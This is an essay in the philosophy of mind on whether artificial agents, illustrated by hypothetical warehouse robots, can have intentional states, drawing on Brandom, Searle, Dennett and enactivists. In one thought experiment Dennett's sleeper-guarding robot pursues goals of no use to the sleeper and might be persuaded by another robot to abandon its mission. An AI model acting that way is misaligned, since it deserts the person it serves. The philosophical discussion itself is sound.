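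Norms of this sort need not be about anything. A community can insist on holding the fork in the left hand, but holding it that way represents nothing. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) therefore adds inference. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" at red objects as reliably as a person, but this would not commit it to anything else. A person who says "That's red" is committed to the thing being coloured, loses the right to call it green, and may have to give reasons. Brandom calls each participant a scorekeeper, who tracks what the others are committed to and entitled to say. On his account, a sentence's meaning depends on how saying it changes these commitments and entitlements.

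Brandom starts from simpler cases, in which members of a community punish one another. In one, people may enter a hut only if they show a certain kind of leaf, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. The penalty could instead be exclusion from a festival. Exclusion changes what the offender may correctly do, so it makes sense only where there are other norms.

In *Intentionality in Action*, Cash (2000) applies the same order of explanation to brains. He argues that actions have intentionality because they count as moves in a norm-governed practice, and that brain states have it only derivatively, through the actions they make possible. On this view, an engineer would not find the meaning of a robot's tone by searching its controller, just as he would not find a rook's power to move in straight lines by searching the wooden piece.

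One objection to the view is that it makes a dog's belief that there is food in the cupboard a belief only in some lesser sense, because a dog doesn't exchange reasons with anyone. Brandom accepts roughly that, but it is hard to believe that the dog's state depends on people's practice of describing it. Beasley, in *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality*, rejects the assumption that intentionality is a single thing, along with the terms "original" and "derived". If there are several kinds, a dog or a robot could have the kind that comes from learning without the kind that comes from giving reasons.

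### Three robots correct a fourth

For artificial agents, the view comes to these requirements:

- Agents correct one another's uses of a signal, and a correction can itself be incorrect.
- What the group treats as correct can differ from what is correct.
- Using a signal commits an agent to further claims and rules out others.

Suppose robots A, B and C have long sounded a tone when the left-hand charger is free. Robot D arrives from another warehouse with a 60% chance of sounding the tone when that charger is occupied. A follows D's tone, finds the charger taken and buzzes, and B and C buzz as well. D's learning rule lowers that chance by 10 percentage points for each buzz, so it falls to 30% after one such episode and to zero after two.

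So far, three robots have only changed what a fourth does, as a thermostat changes what a furnace does. A buzz counts as a correction only if a robot can buzz wrongly. If C buzzes at a correct tone, and A and B then buzz at C, the robots are treating buzzes, like tones, as things that can be wrong. They then meet the first requirement, at least outwardly.

Suppose glare makes A, B and C all see a robot at the left charger when there is none. D has a better angle and sounds the tone, and the others buzz. If the majority decides what is correct, D is wrong. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, social accounts cannot explain how everyone could be wrong about something, and Haugeland himself came to call that a fatal flaw. The robots can partly avoid this problem because they can treat the whole majority's verdict as a mistake. When D drives to the charger and draws current,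 the others detect this, cancel the penalty and rely less on their cameras in bright light.

They would still never correct an error that none of them discovered. Brandom answers that majority agreement doesn't settle what is correct. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what another agent takes itself to be committed to from what it is really committed to, given the facts as the scorekeeper sees them. D can apply this distinction to the other three, who count the charger as taken when it is free. But this shows only that each agent distinguishes being right from seeming right, and a critic can ask what makes one of them right. On the selection view, the answer is simpler. It depends on whether current was available on the left, and a defender of shared norms can give the same answer.

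The robots fail the third requirement, since D's tone commits it to nothing further. To meet it, they need more signals and some bookkeeping. Let a click mean that the left charger is taken and a whistle mean that some charger is free. A then keeps a score for D:

| D's signal | What A holds D to | What A will not accept from D |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The left charger is free, and so some charger is free | A click about the same charger |
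| Click | The left charger is taken | A tone about the same charger |
| Tone and click together | Nothing, until D withdraws one of them | Either signal |

If D sounds the tone and A then finds every charger taken, A buzzes at D for the claim that some charger is free, even though D never whistled.

A programmer could write all this in an afternoon, so it is hard to believe that the outward pattern is enough for intentional states. Brandom's account requires the robots themselves to treat D as committed, but the entry "D is committed to a free charger" is a number in A's memory, and perhaps only the programmer calls it a commitment.

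### Searle's order of explanation

Searle thinks this account gets the order of explanation backwards. In "Collective Intentions and Actions" (1990), he imagines people in a park who all run for shelter when it starts to rain. A dance company could make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, because each has the intention "we are doing this". Searle argues that no collection of "I" intentions adds up to a "we" intention, even with beliefs about what everyone else intends. But he places every "we" intention in an individual's head, because he thinks a society consists only of individuals.

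In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle uses these shared states to explain institutions. In his example, a tribe builds a wall around its territory, and the wall crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over. The stones still mark the boundary if the members go on accepting them as one. A group can give an object a function that its physical structure doesn't provide, as people do with money and words, but accepting something as a boundary is already an intentional state. For Searle, A, B and C lack even individual intentional states, such as the desire to keep dry that the people in the park had.

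Searle's side will object that this leads to a regress, because A cannot treat D's tone as incorrect without representing the tone and the standard it breaks. That representation needs content. If its content comes from others treating A's verdicts as correct or incorrect, their verdicts need content too, and so on.

A defender can reply that treating something as incorrect begins as a shove or a refusal that involves no thought. But if a sanction is only a tendency to shove, it is hard to see how it makes anything wrong, and if it is a judgement, the account is circular. In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) identifies reductionism and circularity as the main charges against Brandom. He finds a reading of *Making It Explicit* that escapes both, though it requires correcting Brandom's description of his own project. Brandom doesn't claim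 to build norms out of anything non-normative. His position is consistent, but it doesn't tell robot builders which components would guarantee a norm.

Cash tries to explain how norms arose without justifying them. On this account, groups that enforced shared practices survived better than other groups, and the ability to attribute beliefs and goals evolved alongside language. People also learned to attribute to themselves the beliefs that others attributed to them, and to live up to those beliefs. If this is right, enforcement could start before anyone had a contentful thought, just as conventions can arise in Skyrms's signalling games without anyone proposing them. A population of artificial agents could in principle develop norms and contentful thoughts in the same way. Searle could accept this history and still ask when enforcement by shoving became a judgement.

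Searle's critics bring a regress argument of their own against him. Something must make a person's thought about chargers be about chargers and not about chargers-or-forklifts. If that something is a second thought that interprets the first, the second needs interpreting too, and the pupil's problem with "add 2" recurs inside the head. Searle replies that a belief doesn't need interpreting, because it has its truth conditions intrinsically and depends on what he calls the Background, a set of abilities that are not themselves representations. His critics don't consider this an explanation, since he cannot say what about a brain gives its states these conditions.

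The two regresses are about equally awkward when the subject is people, because both sides agree that people have attitudes and disagree only about what comes first. Searle's charge is a more serious objection in the case of robots, because it is in question whether they have any attitudes, and a theory that starts from attitudes of treating things as correct can't be used to show that they do.

### A language that nobody means to speak

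The robots emit their tones because their programs make them do so, and they probably have no intention to inform anyone. Many philosophers have tied linguistic meaning to such intentions. In *Language without communication intention*, written in 1981, Strawson (2018) argues that meaning doesn't need them. He describes a community, the As, who think in sentences and sometimes voice their thoughts without any control over it. The others can't help hearing the sounds as sentences they understand. One A comes in and emits "There are mushrooms at the foot of the hill", and another picks up a basket and comes back with it full. Adults grow talkative around children, who learn from what they hear. Visiting linguists could learn the language too, and Strawson sees no reason to deny that it is one.

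If Strawson is right, robots need not intend to communicate in order to mean something. But his story doesn't help the social view much. The As in it never correct one another, yet they seem to share meanings as well as people do. Strawson says that their dispositions to take sounds as meaningful, their "semantic attitudes", are more basic than the community's pattern of use because they cause it. He suggests that even one such creature on its own might be enough for a basic kind of meaning. Those attitudes are intentional states, and he stipulates that the As have them. In that respect, his order of explanation is the same as Searle's.

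Strawson also describes the Bs, who behave exactly like the As but experience nothing. When one B "sees" Jack spluttering in the river and emits "Jack is drowning down by Two-Plank Bridge", the others hurry there and pull him out. Strawson holds that the word "Jack" still refers to nobody, because the Bs understand nothing. He then adds silent onlookers who hear the Bs' sounds as sentences and understand them perfectly. He argues that their presence changes nothing, because the sounds have to mean something to whoever produces them. By the same argument, human observers who learned to read a robot code would not give the robots a language. Strawson's claim that the Bs understand nothing rests on the premise that a thing without experience understands no more than a pocket calculator. He takes this premise to be evident, but a defender of robot meaning will reject it.

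### Whether the states belong to the members or the group

On the social view, the content of A's state depends on how B, C and D treat A's signals, and the content of their states depends on A in the same way. Strictly, then, only the community has original intentionality. The states can still belong to individual members, just as a goal belongs to the player who scores it even though goals exist only within the game.

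A group might also have states that its members lack. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose A, B and C must decide whether to send D to a charger, which makes sense only if the charger is free, it works and the path is clear. They vote on each point separately:

| | Free | Working | Path clear | Send D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
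| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the robots act on the majority's answer to each question, they send D, even though each robot would have decided against it. The group's verdict guides what D does and can be wrong. Anyone who grants a single robot a rudimentary intentional state on those grounds has no obvious reason to deny one to the group. Searle would deny such states to both. On Brandom's account, the group would count as a participant only if others held it to what it said, as courts do with companies.

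### Ants, needles and "quasi-intentional" organisation

Sarosiek (2025), in *From simple rules to quasi intentionality*, looks for something like intentionality in a whole colony whose members have no plan. Her model is based on ants of the species *Camponotus barbaricus*, which build barriers of pine needles. Ten simulated workers start on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each senses only what lies within three cells. A worker carrying a needle drops it with probability

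*P* = 0.1 + 0.4(ρ / ρ<sub>max</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where ρ is the number of needles in the eight surrounding cells and ρ<sub>max</sub> is the highest such number so far in the run. A site that keeps at least one needle for ten time steps becomes 1.2 times as attractive, and again after every further ten. Every 500 steps, a disturbance halves the structure across the whole grid.

Sarosiek calls a system quasi-intentional if it anticipates, adapts and retains what worked, and she measured each of these over 300 runs. In the 100 steps before a disturbance, workers reinforced the structure an average of 0.492 times per step. She reads this as a weak forward bias, though it fell short of her threshold. The average stability of building sites rose from 790 early in a run to 7,086 late in the run. The structures before and after a disturbance overlapped by 0.80 on average, and by more than 0.7 in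 73% of runs.

The labels overstate what these figures show. The workers can't sense the clock that sets off the disturbances, and Sarosiek gives no building rate for other periods, so the first figure is not evidence of anticipation. Her measure of stability counts how long a site has kept a needle, which goes up with time unless something empties the site. A disturbance that halves everything leaves the pattern in place, so much of the overlap may not come from rebuilding. She acknowledges that she hasn't calibrated the model against real colonies or tested it without the attractiveness values that serve as its memory.

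The model shows that a lasting structure can come from local rules and traces left in the surroundings, with no worker representing the whole, as earlier work on insect building also found. It doesn't show that the ants have states that are about anything, and Sarosiek claims no representational content for them. By "quasi-intentional" she means organised as if for a purpose. A needle in the model is never a false report of anything, and no ant treats another's needle as out of place. Sarosiek set the parameters that determine what counts as stable, and she contrasts this with living things, whose norms she traces to what keeps them alive.

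## Dennett's case that no one's intentionality is original

Calling an ant colony "quasi-intentional" suggests that something else has genuine intentionality. Daniel Dennett doubts that anything does, if genuine intentionality has to be original, meaning not derived from any other source. He agrees with Searle that a machine's states mean something only in relation to the purposes the machine serves. But he thinks the same is true of people, so Searle can't use this point to distinguish people from machines.

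### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics, as when we work out where a ball will land. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its design requires, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set without looking inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent:

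1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
2. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
3. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

People who expect a chess computer to take an undefended queen are crediting it with beliefs and desires. Sometimes this strategy doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from a system's design, as when we credit a thermostat with a desire for warmth. It also raises silly possibilities there, such as the thermostat not being in the mood to heat the room.

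For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and over a wide range. He doesn't think there is a further fact about whether the beliefs are real.

### The vending machine

Dennett's first thought experiment concerns the coin tester in an American drinks machine. When a quarter passes the test, the device enters a state that Dennett calls Q. We would say that Q means "this is a US quarter". Certain metal slugs also put the device into Q, and those cases count as mistakes only because the machine's owners wanted quarters.

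Now somebody moves the device to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard machines can't tell the two coins apart. The device accepts everything it accepted before, but different acceptances count as errors:

| Accepted object | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
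| Slug | mistake | mistake |

Dennett says that if the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its state means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin. If the device arrived by accident, its state means nothing when it accepts the first coin, and acquires its new meaning once somebody puts the device to use. He sees no deeper fact to discover about the device.

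Jerry Fodor told Dennett that such examples were irrelevant, because Searle was right about artefacts. Dennett replies that the same rules apply to people. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane, but when a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas in the wider chemical family. Nothing they have said or done favours either reading, so Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which they mean. Fodor and Searle think there must be such a fact, even if nobody can find it.

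Dennett seems right about "glug", but the example supports less than he wants. The tribe plainly doesn't mean "breakfast" by it, so there are still some facts about what the word means. Indeterminate content also isn't the same as derived content. It may be indeterminate whether the warehouse tone is a report or a command, regardless of how the tone got its meaning. The vending machine does show that a state's content can change while its inner workings stay the same, but teleosemantics already allows for that.

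### The robot that guards a sleeper

In the second thought experiment, someone wants to see the year 2401 and will spend the centuries until then unconscious in a capsule. The capsule needs power and protection. A fixed building could supply both, but it couldn't move out of the way of a new motorway. The sleeper therefore puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

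Nobody will be awake to steer, so the robot must make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it must also compete or form alliances with their robots, in a society of artificial agents with no human taking part. Dennett adds that it would need to monitor its own states, and could probably say what it takes them to mean. It will set itself subsidiary goals, which may lead to century-long projects that do the sleeper no good. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

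On Searle's view, Dennett says, the robot still has no original intentionality, because it is only a device for preserving the sleeper. Dennett then argues:

1. If the robot's origin as a device for preserving something else makes its intentionality derived, any similar origin has the same effect.
2. Natural selection produced people as what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls survival machines, which preserve their genes.
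3. So people's intentionality is derived as well.

People can disregard their genes' interests, as anyone who uses contraception does. But the robot can disregard the sleeper's, so this doesn't separate them.

The argument also works in reverse. If people have original intentionality despite their origin, then starting out as a device for something else doesn't rule it out, and the robot might have it too. Fred Dretske similarly told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. Dennett objects, following Fodor, that nothing marks the moment when learning ends and the meaning of a state becomes fixed. He adds that if learning can give a state its content, selection over many generations can do the same for an innate one. These are good objections to denying content to newborn creatures, but they give no reason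 to deny it to the robot once it has learned.

Searle can accept neither version unless he finds a difference between people and the robot other than their origins. He believes the causal powers of brains are such a difference, and the story of the sleeper does nothing to show that he is wrong about those powers.

### Two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) describes two machines that communicate. A wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, scientists find that one button makes the red light flash and the other makes the green light flash. But when they tap the wire, they find that each press sends a string of 10,000 bits, which is almost never the same twice. If they alter a string, the amber light nearly always comes on.

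The scientists find an ordinary computer in each box. They can trace every step from button to light, but they can't predict which light a new string will turn on without running it through box B.

The builders, Al and Bo, then explain how the boxes work. Each had spent years filling a database with facts, from baseball statistics to biological classifications. The first button makes box A pick something listed as true in its database, translate it into English and send it in a standard character code. Box B translates the sentence into its internal language and checks it against its own database. It flashes red for a truth, green for a falsehood and amber for a string that isn't a well-formed English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can light the red lamp by encoding a true sentence, such as "Whales don't fly", and sending it to box B.

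Dennett concludes that the scientists could explain every flash and still miss what the red strings had in common. Some enormously complicated description in terms of bits alone would no doubt pick out the same strings, but nobody could use it. The description "sentences that box B believes" is short, and a child could use it to produce new examples.

A sceptic will say that the boxes have only as-if beliefs. Dennett asks what would change if Al and Bo had been hiding inside, working the lights by the same scheme. We would then explain the flashes by their beliefs, even though their brains also work by physical steps. Some philosophers in the fable answer that Al and Bo *were* inside, in a sense, because they had modelled the databases on their own beliefs.

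That answer is a serious one when the question is about agents without humans. We can't explain why a French and an English encyclopaedia agree about the height of Everest without mentioning what they mean, but their meaning is derived. The same may be true of the boxes, since people supplied both the facts and the English. Two of Steels's colour agents would be a better pair for this purpose, because nobody gave them their word "bolima".

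### A pattern with nobody watching

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains how agents could keep their beliefs after the last observer left, even though the intentional stance is something an observer adopts. On his account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, and such a description can exist even if nobody has devised it. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with checkerboard pictures, each 65 kilobytes before compression. The clean one shrinks to 1 kilobyte, noisier versions to between 19 and 58, and the noisiest doesn't shrink at all.

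The warehouse robots would leave a pattern of this kind. Suppose a machine logs 1,000 rounds, using one bit each for the charger's position, the first robot's signal and the second robot's turn, for a total of 3,000 bits. If the second robot always turns left at a tone and right at a click, the log can omit the turns. With the error rates used earlier (a tone in 90% of rounds with the charger on the left and 20% with it on the right), an efficient code needs only about 600 bits for the signals once the positions are known. The log would shrink to about 1,600 bits plus a few lines of rules, even if no human ever read it.

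However, compressibility isn't enough to show belief, since a log of smoke and fires can also be compressed and smoke has no beliefs. Dennett requires a pattern that attributing beliefs and desires captures better than any simpler description. The two warehouse robots don't show one, because the rule "turn left at a tone" is enough to predict the second robot. The case would be different if that robot went left when its battery was low, sent another robot when its own battery was full, and ignored tones from a robot that had misled it before. Attributing to it a belief about the charger would then replace a long list of rules.

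*Really Real Patterns* (2022), a later paper on Dennett's proposal, finds it unclear how far his account treats beliefs as real. It therefore suggests measuring how hard it is to interpret a system faithfully as having a pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can interpret the system that way. Dennett's side can use this to answer Searle's onlooker, who reads the symbols as chess moves. A line of code turns the robots' tones into reports about chargers, but a chess reading that stayed legal round after round would need more and more special provisions, because the robots' behaviour doesn't follow the rules of chess.

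### Whether selection has any meaning to pass on

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that thoughts have content of their own, and that words and street signs derive theirs from thoughts. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), they find four claims in Dennett's essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality":

- Humans lack original intentionality.
- Humans have only derived intentionality.
- There is no distinction between the two.
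- There is no such thing as original intentionality.

They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile. If there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it is unclear what it means to say that people have only the derived kind. And if all intentionality is derived, the chain of sources never ends. Dennett ends it with natural selection, which he says deserves to be called original if anything does, and this comes close to giving up the fourth claim.

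Adams and Aizawa also argue that Dennett would be wrong to say that nothing has non-derived content even if thoughts got their content from words, or vervet calls got their meaning from the monkeys' involuntary responses. In those cases, the words or the calls would have non-derived content. Their argument allows that content could originate in signals between simple agents.

Searle replies that selection has no purposes from which ours could derive. He credits Darwin with removing purpose from the origin of species. When an engineer writes that signal 7 means "beam in place", the signal's content can come from the engineer's thought, but selection has no thoughts. Dennett concedes most of this. He says that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and that genes are a plain case of as-if intentionality.

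Dennett maintains that natural selection favours things for reasons, as it favoured hearts for pumping. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he pairs Darwin with Alan Turing. Darwin showed that a process can produce a perfect machine without knowing how to make one, and Turing showed that a machine can compute without knowing what arithmetic is. On this view, meaning can likewise come from things that have no meaning themselves.

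That may well be true, but if so, "derived" is the wrong word. On Speaks's definition, intentionality is original if one can't explain it in terms of other intentional phenomena, and a blind process isn't an intentional phenomenon. By that definition, Dennett has sketched how original intentionality could arise. Searle, Adams and Aizawa are right on this point.

But if human content is underived because selection has no purposes, then a blind process that shapes robots' signals also leaves their content underived, unless the people who set up the process supplied that content. Searle could then no longer distinguish people from every robot by the origin of their content alone, and would have to rest his case on causal powers.

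In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa propose that cognitive states must involve intrinsic, non-derived content, though they deliberately leave this hypothesis somewhat open. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) objects that they have no naturalistic theory of what determines such content. They can fault Dennett's argument without such a theory, but they need one to say whether the warehouse robots' states have non-derived content.

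### How rich and how reliable

If Dennett is right, people have no original intentionality either, so artificial agents do not differ from people in lacking it. The remaining questions are how much of the agents' behaviour their states explain, how finely those states distinguish between situations, and how often they are correct. The coin tester has one relevant state with one use, while the sleeper's robot has plans, alliances and opinions about itself.

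Dennett also cares whether an agent grasps its own reasons. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete for food, but the cuckoo surely has no inkling of this. A murderer who knows what he is doing and why is at the other extreme, and Dennett expects many cases in between. The second warehouse robot is close to the cuckoo. A robot that could tell the others why it had turned left, and change its mind when they objected, would have a better grasp of its reasons.

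Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, for brains and silicon alike, but on another ground. Choi identifies intentionality with the existence of a fixed, finite rule that produces correct outputs over a domain of unlimited size. It doesn't matter whether a programmer, training or evolution produced the rule. The accompanying measure divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs, *N*, by the length of the system's description in bits, *C*:

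log<sub>2</sub> *N* / *C*

A table of single-digit products takes about 700 bits, and longer numbers need a bigger table, so the ratio falls towards zero as the table grows. Long multiplication takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. Its ratio for *n*-digit numbers is about 6.6*n*/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits, 8 for a thousand, and grows without limit. Choi says a system "knows" a domain when the ratio grows in this way.

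This measure works well for a machine that Ned Block imagined, which converses by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Choi calculates that even for conversations of 100 words, the machine would need about 10<sup>400</sup> entries, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. But the measure gives odd results in other cases. It implies that a program for long multiplication has intentionality, while the warehouse robots apparently have none because their domain never grows beyond two signals and two charger positions. Choi puts a logic gate in the same class as the robots.

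Choi calls the proposal a competing framework rather than a refutation of Searle on Searle's own terms. Searle could accept every calculation and still ask what the outputs are about. Choi makes correctness relative to a specified domain, so that 1 + 1 = 0, for example, is correct in some systems of arithmetic. When robots signal to one another with no human present, someone or something must still determine which domain their signals belong to. Dennett can at least point to what selection or use has shaped the signals to do.

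## The case that an agent must be alive or conscious

When the second warehouse robot follows a false tone and finds no charger, it has made a mistake by the standard of its own history. Some theorists think this isn't enough for an intentional state, because the mistake doesn't matter to the robot. On one view, things matter only to an agent that must keep itself in existence. On another, a state is about something only if its owner is conscious, or at least could become conscious of it. If either view is right, exchanging signals would not be enough to give the robots intentional states, however long they did it.

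### Autopoiesis, adaptivity and precariousness

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the parts it consists of, including the boundary between it and its surroundings. In a living cell, the standard example, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules that metabolism needs in one place. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

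Maturana and Varela at first described living systems as purposeless machines. Varela later came to think that self-production gives an organism a perspective from which some things are good and others bad. On this view, sugar is food only in relation to an organism whose metabolism needs it, such as a bacterium. People who take this approach call themselves "enactivists" and speak of the bacterium's "sense-making". *Living systems*, a critique of Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, objects that this view of life doesn't follow from the theory of organisms and environments that they inherited.

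Di Paolo argues in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* that autopoiesis alone can't explain sense-making. A cell either keeps producing itself or falls apart, and that doesn't make one way of surviving better than another. He therefore adds adaptivity, which lets organisms "regulate themselves with respect to their conditions of viability". For example, a bacterium is adaptive if it turns round while it still has enough sugar to reach more. Enactivists also require precariousness, meaning that each process in the system would stop if the others didn't sustain it. Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, a cell decays if its processes stop.

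Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, apply these ideas to robots. They accept that an agent needs sensors and motors that connect it to the world, but they think nothing matters from the agent's own perspective unless it also has adaptivity and "constitutive autonomy", which roughly means that it produces and maintains itself. In 1991 Varela and his co-authors cited Rodney Brooks's robots, which reacted to their surroundings without a central plan, as an example of enactive AI. Froese and Ziemke think many researchers would no longer call those robots fully enactive, partly because the robots lack both properties.

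The same reasoning explains why enactivists don't count a reward signal as a stake. Suppose a training program gives a robot +1 for reaching a charger and −1 for missing it. A million misses would not damage the robot. If a programmer swapped the signs, the robot would learn to avoid chargers just as thoroughly, without harm to itself. By contrast, a chemist who rewired a bacterium to swim away from sugar would starve it. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) report and reject the general claim that any mechanism for producing meanings is arbitrary from a program's own standpoint if someone outside the program devised it.

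Animals too can pursue rewards that don't help them survive. In a 1965 experiment, rats had an hour a day to press levers for food or for electrical stimulation of their brains, and some chose the stimulation and starved. Enactivists are right that a reward is not the same as a stake. But the rats presumably wanted the stimulation even though it didn't help them survive, so it isn't obvious that every desire requires a stake.

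### An organism's estimate of its own fitness

A more specific mechanism comes from van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*. He defines fitness as the rate at which an organism can be expected to reproduce, which drops when food is scarce and reaches zero at death. Call this rate *f*<sub>true</sub>. He proposes that organisms also contain a process, spread throughout the body, that produces an estimate of the rate, *f*<sub>est</sub>. The estimate controls how much the organism varies, both in what it learns and in what it passes on:

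variance of change ∝ 1 / *f*<sub>est</sub>

He leaves the exact form to evolution, but with this one, if the estimate falls to a quarter of its value, the variance quadruples and the typical change doubles in size. The process then works as follows:

1. When the estimate is high, the organism changes little, because things are going well.
2. When the estimate is low, the organism changes a great deal, at random. Many changes make matters worse, which lowers the estimate and increases variation again.
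3. When a change happens to help, the estimate rises, variation falls, and the organism stays close to what worked.

Random changes usually fail, but reproduction multiplies the few that succeed, so random change helps on average. Van Hateren's earlier simulations support this part of the theory. An organism doesn't need to change at random when it can already predict the effects of a change from its genes or memory.

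Van Hateren then argues that *f*<sub>est</sub> is about *f*<sub>true</sub>. The two arise largely separately, *f*<sub>est</sub> inside the organism and *f*<sub>true</sub> mostly through the outside world, but they stay linked because lineages with poor estimates die out. The components of the estimate inherit its aboutness. One may stand for food and another for the organism's own health. A component can also be in error, by standing for something that has no effect on fitness. Organisms can combine several components into a symbol such as "danger", and they can align their symbols by communicating. He thinks existing robots can already align symbols in this way, and cites Steels's experiments with colours.

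The theory explains why organisms would have an inner estimate and how its parts could be wrong. It is less clear why a state that controls the amount of random change should be *about* something when a state that controls a left turn is not. Van Hateren says the random step makes the link between inside and outside indirect, so that the estimate represents fitness rather than merely being connected to it. But the estimate still has effects, and it counts as mistaken only because matching the true rate made such estimates useful. Teleosemantics already gives the same account of the warehouse tone, without requiring the robots to reproduce.

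To copy the mechanism into artificial agents, engineers would have to make agents that reproduce by themselves, gathering their own materials and energy. They would also have to supply an initial design that could keep evolving indefinitely and a first version of the internal estimate. The resulting agents would sometimes multiply like a plague and would compete with living things, including people. Van Hateren considers this a compelling reason not to build them.

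He doesn't think giving robots a safer goal than reproduction would work. When experimenters decide which robots reproduce, as they did with Floreano's foraging robots, he holds that the robots' goals remain parasitic on human ones. Suppose engineers replaced the estimate of fitness with an estimate of speed. Successful robots would still have to multiply. If people controlled how they multiplied, the robots would not be autonomous. If the robots multiplied by themselves, their speed would generally have little to do with how many copies they made, so the estimate would no longer track what kept that estimate in existence. Learning and evolution would also tend to turn the goal back into reproduction, unless engineers could keep it from changing. He leaves open whether another design could avoid these difficulties.

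### Menant's "stay alive" constraint

In *Turing Test, Chinese Room Argument, Symbol Grounding Problem. Meanings in Artificial Agents*, Menant (2013) proposes a model in which a system has an internal constraint it must satisfy, and a meaning is the connection between that constraint and some information the system receives. When a paramecium, a single-celled animal, senses acid in the water, the meaning is that the acid is incompatible with staying alive. This meaning makes the paramecium swim away, and it needs no inner language to do so.

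On Menant's account, a meaning belongs to a system only if the constraint also belongs to it. Living things have the constraint of staying alive from the start. A chess program's constraint is to win and a robot's may be to avoid obstacles, but designers supply these constraints, so he calls the resulting meanings derived. He adds that engineers can't give a machine the constraint of staying alive, because nobody understands what life is. He suggests extending living things into machines, and mentions research that puts living neurons into robots' control circuits and research that steers insects electronically.

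The claim about ignorance is weak. People made fire long before they understood combustion, and they bred dogs without knowing genetics. Menant's own suggestion relies on people being able to use life without understanding it. If artificial agents lack a constraint of their own, the reason must lie in the agents and not in what engineers know.

### Robots that can run out of power for good

One test of these views is a hypothetical warehouse in which twelve robots share one charger. Each robot has a 100-unit battery and uses 1 unit a minute. The charger supplies 10 units a minute, enough for at most ten robots. When a battery reaches zero, a fuse blows, wipes the controller and makes the robot impossible to restart. The robots have learned to sound a tone when their charge is low, and the others then give way.

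A false tone can now be fatal. A robot with 40 units could sound it, take the charger and stay nearly seven minutes to fill up, since it gains 9 units a minute after its own use. Another robot that had only 5 units left and gave way would stop for good. These robots have more at stake than a reward, yet every one of the theorists would find something missing:

| | What the robots would still lack |
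|---|---|
| Varela | They don't produce their own parts. A robot with a flat battery keeps its shape on a shelf, whereas a dead cell decays. |
| Di Paolo | They recharge in good time, which resembles adaptivity, but the limit they avoid is a fuse and not the collapse of a process that produces them. |
| Froese and Ziemke | Sensing and acting keep the robots charged without making them autonomous, since somebody else built both the body and its needs. |
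| van Hateren | They don't reproduce, and they have no estimate of their fitness that controls how much they vary. |
| Menant | Engineers installed the need for charge, just as they might install "avoid obstacles". |

If an engineer removed the fuse, a flat battery would only pause the robots, and their behaviour up to that point could stay exactly the same. The possibility of permanent failure therefore doesn't satisfy enactivists, who want the activity that might stop to be the same activity that builds and maintains the agent.

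Suppose the robots also learned to repair their wheels, then to make new wheels from scrap, and finally to build new robots. Each step would bring them closer to meeting the enactivists' requirements. But the tone already had correct and incorrect uses, because robots gave way to it when giving way kept others running. These abilities would make errors matter more to the robots without changing which tones were errors. Botelho and colleagues distinguish what a symbol refers to from how important that thing is to the system, and the theories that start from life seem better suited to explaining importance than reference.

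People also have many beliefs with nothing at stake, such as beliefs about how many moons Jupiter has. Enactivists can answer that only a creature with needs could have developed such beliefs. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent couldn't develop them in another way.

### The reply that bacteria only follow rules

Botelho and colleagues say the critics' argument also applies to bacteria. What a bacterium does at each moment depends on its state and the physical forces acting on it, so in their sense it follows rules, just as a program does. If the apparent meaning of a program's behaviour is only in the observer's head, then so is the meaning of sugar to the bacterium. They also point out that an organism doesn't make everything about itself from within, because it doesn't create the electrical forces that drive its chemistry.

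Enactivists can reply that the bacterium's behaviour maintains the bacterium, whereas a program's behaviour usually doesn't maintain the program. They are right, but they still need to show that this difference determines whether something can have intentional states. Botelho and colleagues recognise that the rule-following objection would apply to humans too, since they think human behaviour also emerges from mechanisms of this kind. Following rules therefore can't rule out having meanings.

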